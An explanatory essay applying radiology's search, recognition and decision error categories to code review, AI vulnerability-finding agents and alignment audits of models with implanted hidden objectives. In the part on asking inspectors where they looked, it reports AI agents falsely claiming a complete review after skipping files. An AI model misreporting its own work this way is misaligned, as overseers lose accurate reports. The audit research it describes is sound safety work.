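# Separating search from recognition when measuring how well AI finds flaws

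## Three ways to miss a flaw

Radiologists, software reviewers and investigators of AI models all search through a large amount of sound material for the small part that is faulty. A reviewer checking a program for security problems might fail to report a dangerous line for one of three reasons. The reviewer never opened the file that contains it, read the line without noticing anything odd, or noticed something odd but decided after some thought that the line was harmless. The report omits the line in every case, so nobody can tell from the report alone which reason applies.

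Such misses occur even where a colleague has to approve every change. Chromium OS, the open-source basis of Google's laptop operating system, requires this kind of review, and security defects still reach the released product. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) searched 404,878 of the project's reviews, found 516 that had caught a security defect, and compared them with reviews that had let one through. The study suggests asking whether the reviewers had the right expertise, whether they spent enough time, and whether the change was too hard to understand. These questions are sensible, but the answers don't show which of the three misses occurred, because a reviewer short of time may leave a file closed, skim it, or approve a line that deserved a second look.

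### The division and its source in radiology

Localization means reaching the place where the flaw is. Recognition means noticing that something there may be wrong. Judgment means deciding whether it is a real flaw worth reporting.

Radiologists have separated these steps since 1978, when Kundel, Nodine and Carmody published a study of clinicians' eye movements over chest X-rays. In *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, Wu and Wolfe (2019) describe the three kinds of miss that came from that study. In a search error, the reader's eyes never rest on the abnormality. In a recognition error, they rest on it briefly and move on, with no sign that the reader noticed anything of interest. In a decision error, they stay on it for a long time or keep returning to it, which suggests that it caught the reader's attention, but the reader still does not report it. Radiology therefore uses "search"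 to mean localization and "decision" to mean judgment.

The recognition error is the hardest of these to believe, because people tend to assume that they notice what they look at. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which 20 of 24 radiologists looking for small growths in the lung failed to notice a picture of a gorilla in the scan, even though their eyes had rested on it for about a third of a second on average.

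An AI model can have hidden flaws too, and a model audit looks for hidden goals or unwanted behaviour. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, define alignment audits as investigations into whether models have undesired objectives. A model shows a behaviour only in response to some input, so the "place" an auditor has to reach is a question, a situation or a signal inside the network. In an example from *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an automated auditor examined a model's internal signals, hypothesised that the model recommended bottled water too often, and then checked. Forming the hypothesis was recognition, and checking it was judgment.

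| The step that fails | X-ray | Source code | AI model under audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localization (search error) | The eyes never rest on the growth | The reviewer never opens the file or never gets to the line | The auditor never tries the input that brings out the behaviour |
| Recognition (recognition error) | The eyes rest on it briefly and move on | The reviewer reads the line and takes it for ordinary code | The behaviour appears in the transcript and the auditor reads on |
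| Judgment (decision error) | The radiologist studies the spot and calls it normal | The reviewer suspects the line and decides that it is safe | The auditor notices the odd answer and puts it down to chance |

Radiologists also use a coarser split. *Understanding and Confronting Our Mistakes* (2015) separates perceptual errors, in which the reader does not see the abnormality, from cognitive errors, in which the reader sees it but does not grasp its meaning or importance. *Errors in visual search* (Li, Wolfe and Hulleman, 2025) cites estimates that 60–80% of radiologists' errors are perceptual, and it counts both search errors and recognition errors as perceptual. So a hospital that knows only that most of its misses are perceptual can't tell whether its radiologists never looked at the abnormality or looked at it without noticing it.

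Security researchers draw a similar distinction. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) separates detection, which means deciding whether code that somebody has already selected is vulnerable, from localization, which means deciding which code to select. *Hackers vs testers*, an older comparison of how software testers and hackers work, lists exploring a program, recognizing a vulnerability and reporting it as separate stages. Its reporting stage includes convincing somebody else that the risk is real.

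### Terms for code, agents and scores

In software, a location can be a function, a file or a repository. A function is a named block of code that does one job, a file usually holds several functions, and a repository holds all the files in a software project. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to make the software do something its owners do not want.

Two public catalogues track such flaws. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly known vulnerability in a particular product its own number. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) numbers the classes of mistake, so a single CWE number covers thousands of similar vulnerabilities. For example, CWE-416 is "use after free", in which a program keeps using memory it has already given back.

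A patch is the change that repairs a vulnerability. The lines it changes show roughly where the flaw was, so researchers can use them as an answer key. Researchers also give a system the repaired code, called the patched twin, to see whether it still reports a flaw.

An agent is a language model that chooses its own next steps and uses tools such as file search. The scaffold is the program around the model that feeds it material, gives it tools and filters its answers. A test score measures the model and the scaffold together. Tests differ in how much work they leave to the system. Some supply cropped input, which researchers have already cut down to the part that contains the flaw. An outcome test scores only the final result, such as a crash or a working exploit.

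Sensitivity is the share of real flaws that an inspector reports, and specificity is the share of sound items that the inspector correctly leaves unreported. What the two figures mean in practice depends on prevalence, the share of inspected items that really contain a flaw. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, gives the standard case: in North America, breast screening is likely to find three or four cancers among every 1,000 women. Write *s* for sensitivity, *c* for specificity and *p* for prevalence. The share of reports that are correct is then

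*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)).

Suppose that *s* and *c* are both 90% and that 4 items in 1,000 are flawed. On average, the inspector reports 3.6 of the 4 flawed items and 99.6 of the 996 sound ones, so about one report in 29 is correct. In a test that pairs every flawed item with its patched twin, half the items are flawed, and nine in ten of the same inspector's reports are correct. Most functions in a working repository are sound, so its share of flawed items is much closer to the screening clinic's than to the paired test's.

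### What one score leaves open

Sensitivity over a whole repository is the product of three rates: the share of flaws the system reaches, the share of those it notices, and the share of those it judges to be real. A system that reaches 30% of the flaws, notices 90% of what it reaches and correctly judges 90% of what it notices will report about 24% of them. On cropped input the same system could score 81%, because the researchers have already located the flaws for it. Multiplying a cropped score by a localization rate from another test is an unreliable way to estimate whole-repository sensitivity, because flaws that are hard to reach may also be harder to recognize.

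An experiment with planted defects shows that localization can strongly affect whether an agent reports a flaw. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five reviewing tasks and recorded every line of text that the agents' tools showed them. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. In 67.9% of runs, the agent saw no part of at least one file it had to review. The 83.2% reflects both recognition and judgment, since an agent that read a defect but did not report it may have overlooked it or dismissed it. The experiment also did not assign reading at random, so some of the gap may arise because the agents that read more were also more thorough in other ways.

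A model that is good at locating flaws may still be poor at judging whether a flaw is present. *Antares* (2026) introduces a family of small language models trained to find the vulnerable files in a repository. Priyanshu and colleagues found that the largest did this about as well as the best general-purpose model, but it still named files in about 97% of repositories after the developers had patched the flaw.

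Training of that kind helps with failures of localization, and so does marking the places to inspect. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, students looked for a letter T among Ls on a noisy background, and putting yellow boxes around all the letters reduced misses of the faintest targets. The eye-tracking data suggest that the boxes helped mainly by getting students to look at places they would otherwise have skipped. Most of the remaining misses were recognition errors, which boxes do little to prevent.

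A radiologist who looks at the right spot and dismisses it needs a different prompt from one who never looks there. Wu and Wolfe imagine an eye-tracking computer that could warn radiologists when they have not looked at a region, or when they have spent a long time on a spot without marking it and may want to reconsider. An early study found that the second kind of feedback helped radiologists. In other settings, telling people where they had looked did not help much. For software, *Sifting the Noise* (2026) treats judgment as a separate task, using agents to filter out false alarms.

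Improving a system therefore requires knowing why it misses flaws, and a few studies have tried to find out. In *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection*, Xue, Akbarpour and colleagues (2026) ran agents 14,800 times on 100 known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, using 37 different sets of written instructions. Only 11.1% of runs correctly named the function, statement and class of weakness, although the researchers had told the agents which files to inspect. An automated evaluator then assigned each failed run one main cause. In the largest category, at 29.3%, the agent had the relevant code available but did not meaningfully analyse it. The agent misread code in 7.6% and stopped investigating a suspicion before settling the decisive question in 4.2%. In another 1.3%, it had the finding but lost or garbled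 it before the final report, a kind of miss that the eye-tracking scheme does not include. The evaluator attributed much of the remainder to gaps in the instructions.

These shares are approximate. Human annotators confirmed about four in five of the evaluator's labels in a sample of 374, and the largest category combines code that an agent never opened with code that it only skimmed. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) describes a purer failure of localization, in which a system can identify risky programming interfaces but never examines the code that calls them.

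Audits of AI models raise the same problem. After its models were involved in real cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote that its pre-release auditing had not warned it that misalignment of such severity was present. The audit missed something, but the miss could have arisen at any of the three steps. *AuditBench* (2026) tests agents that investigate models with deliberately implanted hidden behaviours. In two thirds of the runs that offered one useful tool, the agents never called it, which is a failure to look. The study also finds that verifying whether evidence supports a hypothesis is easy, while coming up with the right hypothesis among a great many is hard. If that holds generally, judgment is the lesser difficulty in audits, and an auditor's skill at checking someone else's suspicion is a poor guide to how many hidden behaviours the auditor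 would find alone.

### Where the analogy strains

This division applies to software only by analogy. An eye tracker measures where a person looks and for how long. The nearest equivalent for an agent is the transcript of its tool calls, which shows which lines entered the model's context but not how the model interpreted them. Unless the model writes down its suspicion, researchers can't tell whether it read past a flaw or noticed it and dismissed it. That boundary is rough even in radiology. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* points out that researchers usually draw it with a single cut-off in viewing time, which may misclassify errors because different abnormalities take different amounts of time to recognize.

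Asking inspectors where they looked is no substitute for such records. Wu and Wolfe report that people who had just searched a picture remembered where they had looked no better than they could guess where someone else would have looked. In tests by Smyth and colleagues, agents explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the runs in which they had skipped at least one file.

A growth on an X-ray is in one spot, but a software flaw may lie in how code in several places interacts. Xue and colleagues describe an agent that found the code handling a timeout and the code releasing a block of memory, but missed a use-after-free vulnerability because it did not connect the two. This can be called a recognition error, since the agent had found both pieces of code, but it differs from a radiologist looking away from a growth too soon.

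The steps do not always come in order, either. A reviewer who finds a suspicious line often has to search again to see what happens to the data elsewhere in the program before deciding whether the line is dangerous. *Sifting the Noise* found that models without the full context often overestimated how far data from an outside user could travel through the code. Agents that could explore the code opened at least one further file before giving a verdict in 51.2% of cases.

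## Eye-tracking studies of missed findings in radiology

Radiology's three categories of missed findings come from a small 1978 study. Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded the eye movements of four readers as they searched 60 chest X-rays for lung nodules, small round growths that can be an early sign of cancer. Thirty-six of the X-rays contained a nodule. The researchers modelled the task as four steps: orientation, in which the reader takes in the whole X-ray, then scanning, pattern recognition and decision-making. Search, recognition and decision errors are failures at the last three steps, respectively.

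### How gaze sorted the misses

The eyes move in jumps and rest for a fraction of a second between them. Researchers call each rest a fixation, and a person sees fine detail only close to the fixated point. Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019), in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, explain how the 1978 study classified each miss by how close the reader's gaze came to the nodule and how long it stayed there. If the gaze never came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, about 3 centimetres on a film seen from 60 centimetres away, the miss was a search error. If the gaze came that close but stayed for less than 600 milliseconds, it was a recognition error, because the researchers assumed that the reader had not picked the nodule out from the background. If the gaze stayed longer, it was a decision error, because they assumed that the reader had picked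 the nodule out but failed to match it to the signs of disease. By this method, about 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

The distance cut-off concerns what the eye can resolve, which experimenters can test directly. Wu and Wolfe describe a test in which observers saw chest films for only 300 milliseconds, about the length of one fixation. Observers found half as many nodules when the nodule lay 5 degrees from where they were looking. The time cut-off concerns what the reader was thinking, which an eye tracker does not record. A follow-up by the team that ran the test gives some support for a time cut-off, since looking for longer than 300 milliseconds did not improve recognition but did make decisions more accurate. That fits the idea that extra time goes into deciding, though it would put the boundary at 300 milliseconds, not 600.

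The percentages also rest on very few misses. If all four readers saw all 36 films with nodules, there were 144 chances to miss one. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* (Van De Luecht and Reed, 2021) lists the study's sensitivity as 85%, which would leave about 20 misses. Reclassifying one of them would change a category's share by about five percentage points.

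Nodules were also far more common in the 1978 films than cancers are in a screening clinic. Brunyé and colleagues describe laboratory searches in which observers found about 93% of targets when half the images contained one, and about 70% when only 1% did. Radiologists also missed more cancers in test cases that researchers slipped into their ordinary work than in the same cases read in a laboratory. One explanation is that people stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. If so, search errors probably make up a larger share of the misses in a clinic than they did in the 1978 study.

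### How the shares change with the image

Wolfe writes that researchers have traditionally thought the three types of error were about equally common in images of bone, breast and lung. Individual studies have found proportions that are far from equal.

*Detection or decision errors?* (Manning, Ethell and Donovan, 2004) found no search errors. Seven experienced radiologists read 120 chest images containing 81 nodules and missed 27.2% of the nodules. Four of them also had their eyes tracked on a subset of the images. These four looked at every nodule they missed there, for an average of 3.1 seconds, half as long as they spent on the nodules they reported. In 65% of the misses, the gaze lasted more than one second, the study's cut-off. A cut-off of 600 milliseconds could only have raised that share, so the choice of cut-off does not explain the difference from the 45% found in 1978.

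They also scored each nodule's conspicuousness from its size, contrast, edge sharpness and surrounding noise. The missed nodules scored about the same as the ones the radiologists found. The test images contained a limited range of sizes and contrasts, but the result suggests that a sharper picture would not have prevented many of these misses.

Computed tomography (CT) replaces the single film with a stack of cross-sections, so radiologists have much more to search. Williams and Drew (2019), in *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, note that a chest CT can contain a thousand images. A nodule between 4 and 10 millimetres wide takes up 0.01% or less of the scanned volume and appears in only a handful of those images.

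Rubin, Roos and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing search, recognition, and decision in the detection of lung nodules*, measured how much of a lung scan radiologists look at. They placed 157 artificial nodules, each 5 millimetres wide, at random in 40 scans and tracked the eyes of 13 radiologists. They counted any part of the lung within about 3 centimetres of a gaze point as searched. On average, the radiologists searched 26.7% of the lung in a little over three minutes. The searched region contained between 86 and 143 of the 157 nodules, depending on the radiologist.

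The results for two of these readers show why the share of misses that are search errors can mislead. Of 157 nodules, the weaker reader's gaze passed near 100, and that reader reported 47 of them. The other misses were 57 search errors, where the reader's gaze never came near the nodule, so 53 of the 110 misses were nodules the reader came near but did not report. The stronger reader's gaze passed near 124 nodules, and that reader reported 103, which leaves 33 search errors and 21 nodules passed but not reported. Search errors made up 52% of the weaker reader's misses and 61% of the stronger reader's, although the stronger reader made far fewer of them. When an inspector gets better at recognition, the share of search errors rises even if the inspector searches no worse than before.

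On average, the searched quarter of the lung contained about three quarters of the nodules. Wu and Wolfe take this as a sign that experts learn which areas they can skip. But such knowledge would be little help with nodules placed at random. It seems more likely that the radiologists noticed something at the edge of their vision and moved their eyes towards it.

Radiologists also differ in how they move through a stack of image slices. Drew and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 24 radiologists looking for lung nodules and found two styles. "Drillers" keep their eyes on one region of the lung and scroll quickly through its depth. "Scanners" look widely across each slice and move slowly to the next. Williams and Drew report that scanners made more search errors, drillers made more recognition errors, and drillers did better overall.

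Drillers also tended to read more CT scans each week, so practice may explain part of their advantage. *Search of low-contrast liver lesions in abdominal CT* (2020) again found that drillers did better and covered more of the scan in only slightly more time. It notes that proving cause and effect would require the same readers to try both styles. A separate study of abdominal and pelvic scans found no difference in accuracy.

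In virtual colonoscopy, the reader watches a simulated flight through a three-dimensional model of the colon. A study that Williams and Drew describe found almost no search errors, and most of the misses were recognition errors. This may be because the flight carries the reader past the colon wall, leaving fewer choices about where to go.

In breast tomosynthesis, an X-ray technique that produces a stack of thin slices through the breast, the split between search and recognition errors depended on the target. Misses of microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium, were divided evenly between the two, while misses of masses were mainly recognition errors. Readers also found microcalcifications more easily on a single slice than in the full stack, but the format made no difference for masses. The researchers suggested that readers of a stack look directly at less of each image and rely more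 on peripheral vision, which works poorly for very small targets.

| Images and target | Search errors | Recognition errors | Decision errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, nodules (1978 study) | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Chest X-ray, nodules (Manning and colleagues) | None | 35% | 65% |
| Lung CT, artificial nodules (Rubin and colleagues, two readers) | 52% and 61% | The other 48% and 39%, not separated from decision errors | Included with recognition errors |
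| Virtual colonoscopy (Williams and Drew) | Almost none | Most | A minority |
| Breast tomosynthesis, microcalcifications (Williams and Drew) | About half | About half | Few if any |
| Breast tomosynthesis, masses (Williams and Drew) | A minority | Most | A minority |

Radiology therefore has no standard ratio to use as an estimate for software reviewers or AI agents. The ratio depends on the kind of material and how it is presented to the inspector. Wu and Wolfe expect the move from flat images to stacks to reduce decision errors, because a stack clarifies shapes that look ambiguous when they overlap, but to increase search errors, because there is more to look through. They add that nobody has yet done the studies needed to confirm this.

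### Satisfaction of search

Radiologists are more likely to miss an abnormality when they have already found another one in the same image. They have known about this since the 1960s and call it satisfaction of search, because they first thought that readers were satisfied once they found something and stopped looking. If that were the whole explanation, most of these misses would be search errors.

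Samuel, Kundel, Nodine and Toto (1995) tracked radiologists' eyes as they read chest X-rays, with up to 30 seconds for each. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* reports that the radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. Recognition errors rose by 20% when a film contained several abnormalities instead of one. The radiologists spent less time on films with several abnormalities, which would fit with stopping early, but time ran out in more than 80% of the readings, so that comparison is hard to interpret.

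Berbaum and colleagues developed the usual test for the effect. They show readers the same image with and without an added, simulated nodule, and check whether the nodule makes readers miss the original abnormality. In an early study, the effect appeared even though readers spent as long on the films with the nodule as on those without it. Wu and Wolfe describe an eye-tracking study by the same group in which 58% of the misses were decision errors, 35% were recognition errors and very few were search errors. In some abdominal examinations, however, the group found mostly search errors.

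Finding one abnormality can also make a reader more cautious about reporting the next. Brunyé and colleagues describe later work by Berbaum's group in which a nodule on the film changed readers' willingness to report others but did not reduce their ability to detect them. In studies with this pattern, readers miss more abnormalities but raise fewer false alarms. This is a change in judgment, so getting readers to look in more places would not prevent it.

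Another explanation is that the first finding primes readers to look for more of the same. In a simulated baggage search, people missed fewer second items when the two items were alike. A further explanation is that the first finding occupies attention and memory that the reader needs to find the next. Evidence for this comes from letter searches, where people found more second targets when the first disappeared from the screen as soon as they found it.

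Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) report new evidence for the original explanation in *Satisfaction of search*. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and asked 60 volunteers to find them. The volunteers found 58.3% of the faint faces that appeared alone, but 48.1% of the same faces when the scene also contained an obvious one. On trials where they missed a faint face, they searched for an average of 12.8 seconds if they had already found an obvious face and 16.5 seconds if the faint face was alone. Volunteers who gave up sooner after a first find tended to show a larger drop in detection, although the correlation was modest. Eighteen radiologists found 68.5% of the faint faces that appeared alone and 50.0% of those beside an obvious one.

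The experiment did not track eye movements, so it cannot show whether people had looked at the faces they missed. It also imposed a time limit averaging 30 seconds a scene, which may have encouraged people to stop early. Together with the eye-tracking studies, the experiment suggests that satisfaction of search has several causes and can cause failures at any of the three steps. A test that plants only one flaw in each item cannot detect the effect, whether the inspector is a radiologist or an AI agent.

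### Objections to the time cut-off

Researchers have not agreed on how long a gaze separates a recognition error from a decision error. The 1978 study used 600 milliseconds, and Mello-Thoms and colleagues later used 1,000. If a radiologist looks at a nodule for 800 milliseconds and does not report it, the miss is a decision error by the 1978 threshold and a recognition error by the later one.

Cain and colleagues tried to derive the boundary between recognition and decision errors from data. They recorded eye movements over thousands of searches for letters and arrived at a cut-off about a quarter as long as the one usually used in radiology. Williams and Drew report that even with this cut-off there was little sign of two distinct kinds of miss. The data better fit a model in which a person gathers evidence throughout a look and responds once there is enough. In that model, recognition and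 decision errors are the same failure and differ only in how much evidence the person had gathered before moving on.

Brunyé and colleagues point out that people also look for a long time at things they cannot make out, so a long look may not be the sign of recognition that the 1978 rule takes it to be. Several results fit this. Manning and colleagues found that radiologists spent more than a second on nearly 80% of the spots they reported, including the false alarms. *Examining the Visual Search Behaviour of Experts* (2025), which tracked specialists grading photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, found longer viewing times overall for wrong answers than for right ones.

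The nodule's visibility also matters. Carmody, Nodine and Kundel found that radiologists look back and forth between a possible nodule and normal anatomy to tell them apart, and Williams and Drew report that they do so more often when the nodule is faint. These looks add up, so a single cut-off may count a faint nodule as recognized only because it took longer to examine. Experience can distort the result in the opposite direction. Experts spend less time on nodules than trainees do, and more of the experts' misses count as recognition errors, but this may only mean that they look faster.

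Viewing time may be the wrong thing to measure. *Microsaccade Dynamics Enhance Nodule Detection and Discriminate Reader Expertise Levels* (2026) examined the tiny movements that the eyes make while they seem to rest on one point. It found that viewing time alone was not enough for detection, and that making these movements while looking at an abnormality could be critical, especially when the abnormality was subtle. If so, two looks of equal length can give a reader different chances of noticing the same nodule.

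Asking readers to think aloud avoids the need for a time cut-off. Berbaum and colleagues had radiologists talk through their reading of chest X-rays and counted a miss as a decision error only when the radiologist had consciously considered the abnormality. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* reports that this method classified fewer misses as decision errors than the time cut-off did, and more as recognition errors. But the radiologists also made fewer satisfaction-of-search errors while talking, perhaps because talking made them more deliberate. Researchers who ask an AI agent to write down its suspicions may face the same problem, since the request could change how the agent searches.

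### Objections to the distance cut-off

The distance cut-off also has a weakness, because nobody knows exactly how much a reader takes in around each fixation. Kundel and colleagues once estimated that the most useful area for finding nodules has a radius of 3.5 degrees. Van De Luecht and Reed give a radius of 5 degrees for chest X-rays and a figure of 2.7 degrees for CT. Williams and Drew, in *Distraction in diagnostic radiology* (2017), cite 5 degrees as a diameter, which implies a quarter of the area that a 5-degree radius would. They used 2.5 degrees in their CT study, because the 5-degree figure came from flat images and nobody knew whether it held for stacks of CT slices.

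The smaller the area that researchers assume a radiologist takes in around each fixation, the less of the image counts as searched, and the more misses they class as search errors. Two CT studies reported that radiologists covered 69% and 26.7% of the lung, and *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (2019) suggests that the gap may come partly from different assumptions about this area. Rubin, Tall and colleagues found in *Perception of Lesions in the Gaze Cone Periphery* that the area changes with the size of the nodule and the complexity of the lung tissue behind it, so no single figure would fit every case.

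People can also notice that something is wrong before they know where it is. Radiologists who saw chest X-rays for only 200 milliseconds classified about 70% of them correctly. In another experiment, described by Wu and Wolfe, radiologists who glimpsed a mammogram could tell normal from abnormal better than chance, but could not locate the abnormality better than chance. Findings like these led Kundel and Nodine to revise their account of expert reading and propose that an expert first recognizes that something is abnormal and then searches for it.

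In a stack of images, a reader can fail to look at a nodule either by never opening the slice that contains it or by opening the slice and looking elsewhere. Williams and Drew note that the 1978 scheme counts both as search errors, although the two failures probably have different causes.

### What survives the objections

Wu and Wolfe accept that any figure for how much of an image a reader has examined depends on an assumption about the area around each fixation. They argue that comparisons are more reliable. If researchers make the same assumption for two conditions, they can reasonably say that readers looked at more of the image in one than in the other, unless there is reason to think the area changed.

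The same reasoning supports comparing shares of errors within a study, as long as that condition holds. It holds fairly well when the same readers look for the same kind of nodule with and without help. For example, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, tracked three radiologists to find out how highlight boxes affect their search. The condition holds less well for the two targets in breast tomosynthesis. A reader can see a mass further from the point of gaze than a speck of calcium, so using one distance for both may misjudge how many misses of each kind were search errors.

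The distinction between places a reader never looked near and places the reader did look at is also firmer than the distinction between recognition and decision. In Rubin, Roos and colleagues' CT study, 13 readers each had 157 nodules to find, for a total of 2,041 chances. In about a quarter of these, or roughly 500, the nodule lay outside the searched region, more than 3 centimetres from any gaze point. Only two of the radiologists' 992 correct reports were of nodules outside that region. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, quotes the researchers as putting the likelihood of finding such a nodule at less than 1%.

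Three centimetres is a generous allowance for a nodule 5 millimetres wide, so some of the nodules counted as searched may never have been in clear view. The study reported a single success rate for recognition and decision combined. *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* (2025) likewise divides perceptual misses only by whether the radiologist examined the affected area.

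## Radiology experiments that give the reader the location

An eye tracker shows where a reader looked, but researchers still have to infer why the reader missed something. They can test an explanation more directly by doing part of the search for the reader. If readers miss nodules mainly because they never look in the right place, they should miss far fewer once they know where to look. In experiments since the 1970s, such help has sometimes improved performance and sometimes made it worse.

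### Films shown in pieces

Dividing a film into sections makes it harder for a reader to skip part of it. In *Global and segmented search for lung nodules of different edge gradients* (1980), Carmody, Nodine and Kundel had staff and trainee radiologists look for lung nodules either on a whole chest film or on six sections of it, shown one at a time. The researchers expected the sections to reduce search errors, which had made up about 30% of the misses in the 1978 study. With the sections, the radiologists found no more nodules and reported more false ones. Carmody, Nodine and Kundel's *Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning* (1981) puts the increase in false reports at 37%.

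The researchers suspected that the sections had kept the radiologists from comparing faint shadows with normal anatomy elsewhere on the film. One radiologist in the 1980 study alternated between two sections before deciding, and had similar false-alarm rates with sections and whole films.

Because the earlier result came from only one reader, the researchers tested the idea further with three observers. The observers stared at a cross marking the spot where a nodule might be, then saw the chest image for at most 480 milliseconds, which left no time to compare the spot with other anatomy. At the longest exposure, they recognized all of the most visible nodules but only 53% of the least visible. Nodule detection stopped improving once the exposure reached 180 milliseconds, which suggests that the missing information was elsewhere on the film.

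Four radiologists then searched freely while an eye tracker recorded them. They looked away from a nodule and back again in 19% of the cases they reported with high confidence and 83% of those they reported with low confidence. All the films were copies of two normal chests with nodules added, so the observers had an unusually good chance to learn the normal anatomy. With a new patient, radiologists may depend on such comparisons even more.

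Van De Luecht and Reed report that training readers to inspect chest X-rays in a fixed order made them cover more of the image but did not make them better at finding nodules.

### Judging features one at a time

Swensson, Hessel and Herman went further and removed the search altogether, in experiments they reported in several papers, including two from 1977 and 1982. *A two-stage detection model applied to skilled visual search by radiologists* (Swensson, 1980) describes two series of these experiments. In the first, eight radiologists read 27 chest films containing 47 subtle but medically important abnormalities. The films also contained 82 harmless features that the researchers chose because they looked like abnormalities.

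The radiologists read the films under three conditions. In the first, they searched freely. In the second, they reported only what they found inside areas that the researchers had designated. In the third, they judged each of the 129 features in turn after the researchers had given its exact location and named the suspected abnormality. Designating areas led the radiologists to report more real abnormalities and more harmless features, but did not consistently help them tell the two apart. When the researchers pointed out each feature, all eight radiologists became worse at telling them apart.

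The second series used 48 simulated lung nodules and 222 places where normal anatomy resembled a nodule. All six radiologists again did better when they had to search. They also did better when looking for any kind of abnormality than when looking only for nodules.

These results are surprising, because searching gives a reader another chance to miss a real abnormality. Swensson explains them with a model in which a feature must pass two tests before the radiologist reports it. How much it stands out, *X*, must exceed one threshold to attract the radiologist's attention, and how convincing it looks on closer inspection, *Y*, must then exceed another.

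If a trained glance separates real abnormalities from harmless features better than deliberate inspection does, readers who search will pass over many harmless features that they would have accepted as real on inspection. Pointing a reader to a feature skips this filtering. Overlooking features at random could not produce the same improvement, because it would remove real and harmless ones in equal proportion.

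The model shows that such a mechanism could produce the results, but the evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect. The general model has seven adjustable parameters, and Swensson had to assume values or relationships for some of them. The model fit the first series only if the two tests had a correlation above 0.4, but it fit the nodule series best when they were unrelated. The choice of harmless features also matters, because judging 222 convincing imitations is harder for a radiologist than judging ordinary patches of lung.

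### Circles around suspicious places

Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski (1990) tracked radiologists' eyes during a first look at each chest image, circled the places where the gaze had stayed for more than a second, and let the radiologists look again. Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel (1993), in *Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images*, report that performance rose by 16% on a score that accounts for where readers place their marks. Compared with a second look without circles, correct reports rose by 20% and false ones fell by 27%. The circles marked only places the radiologists had already looked at for some time, so the gain must have come mainly from better recognition or judgment.

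A repeat of the experiment used circles around places likely to contain a tumour, chosen without eye-movement data. Performance rose by 21%, so the benefit did not depend on knowing where the reader had looked. In another study, dashed circles and other incomplete outlines worked less well. They tended to increase correct reports but also produced more false reports than a complete circle did.

To find out why a circle helps, Krupinski and colleagues showed trainee radiologists 40 chest images, half of which contained a faint simulated tumour. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, five trainees who searched freely for 15 seconds scored 0.502. When two short lines showed them the location just before the image appeared, they scored 0.608, although they then saw the image for only a fifth of a second. When a circle also surrounded the location on the image, they scored 0.767.

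The circle gave the trainees no new information about where to look, yet it helped more than the lines had. Extending the viewing time to two seconds made no significant difference in a second group. Eye tracking showed that 15% of fixations landed directly on the tumour with a circle and 8% without one.

Hiding the surroundings had much the same effect as drawing a circle. Without a circle, the trainees' false-alarm rate fell from 43% to 29% when they saw only a quarter of the image outside the marked region. Hiding the surroundings made little difference when there was a circle. Krupinski and colleagues conclude that a circle helps the reader ignore nearby anatomy that resembles a tumour.

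In the last experiment, some images had a second tumour just outside the circled region, and the researchers asked trainees to report on both areas. The circle raised detection inside the region from 59% to 81% but lowered detection just outside it from 35% to 18%.

These results seem to contradict the earlier ones, in which readers did worse when they saw only part of a film or when someone pointed out each feature. Some of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers chose normal regions for comparison. Swensson's radiologists judged harmless features chosen because they resembled disease. Krupinski and colleagues circled normal regions that matched the tumour locations anatomically, whether or not they looked suspicious. The radiologists who saw films in sections also still had to search every section, so they had many more places to raise a false alarm than trainees who judged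 one marked spot.

The difficulty of the search also affects whether circles help. In *The effect of feedback on performance in a fracture detection task* (2005), Donovan, Manning and colleagues showed 32 wrist X-rays to eight experienced readers and three groups of students. They then showed each image again with circles where the reader's eyes had rested, with larger circles for longer looks. The experienced readers and the third-year radiography students became less accurate, while the other students' accuracy did not change significantly.

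Finding a wrist fracture takes little searching, and experienced readers correctly reported some fractures without looking directly at them. Donovan and colleagues suggest that a forced second look made these readers less certain. Their experiment had no second look without circles, so it can't separate the effect of the circles from the effect of looking again.

Pointing out a location can therefore change how a reader judges it, for better or worse, so the resulting improvement is not a clean measure of how many misses came from failing to find the location.

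### Scores that take account of location

Radiologists are usually scored with receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis. The reader gives each image one rating for how confident they are that it contains disease. Researchers then pick a threshold, count every image rated above it as reported diseased, and calculate the share of diseased images reported (the sensitivity) and the share of healthy images reported. Plotting these two shares for every threshold gives a curve. The area under it (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy one, counting ties as half.

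One rating per image can't show whether the reader found the right spot. If a film has a nodule in the left lung, and the reader gives the film a high rating because of a harmless blood vessel in the right lung, ROC analysis counts the rating as a success.

In localization ROC (LROC) analysis, observers give a rating and the location of the most suspicious region. *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task* explains that researchers use it when observers do not know where the lesion might be and must search for it. A high rating counts as a success only if the location is also correct.

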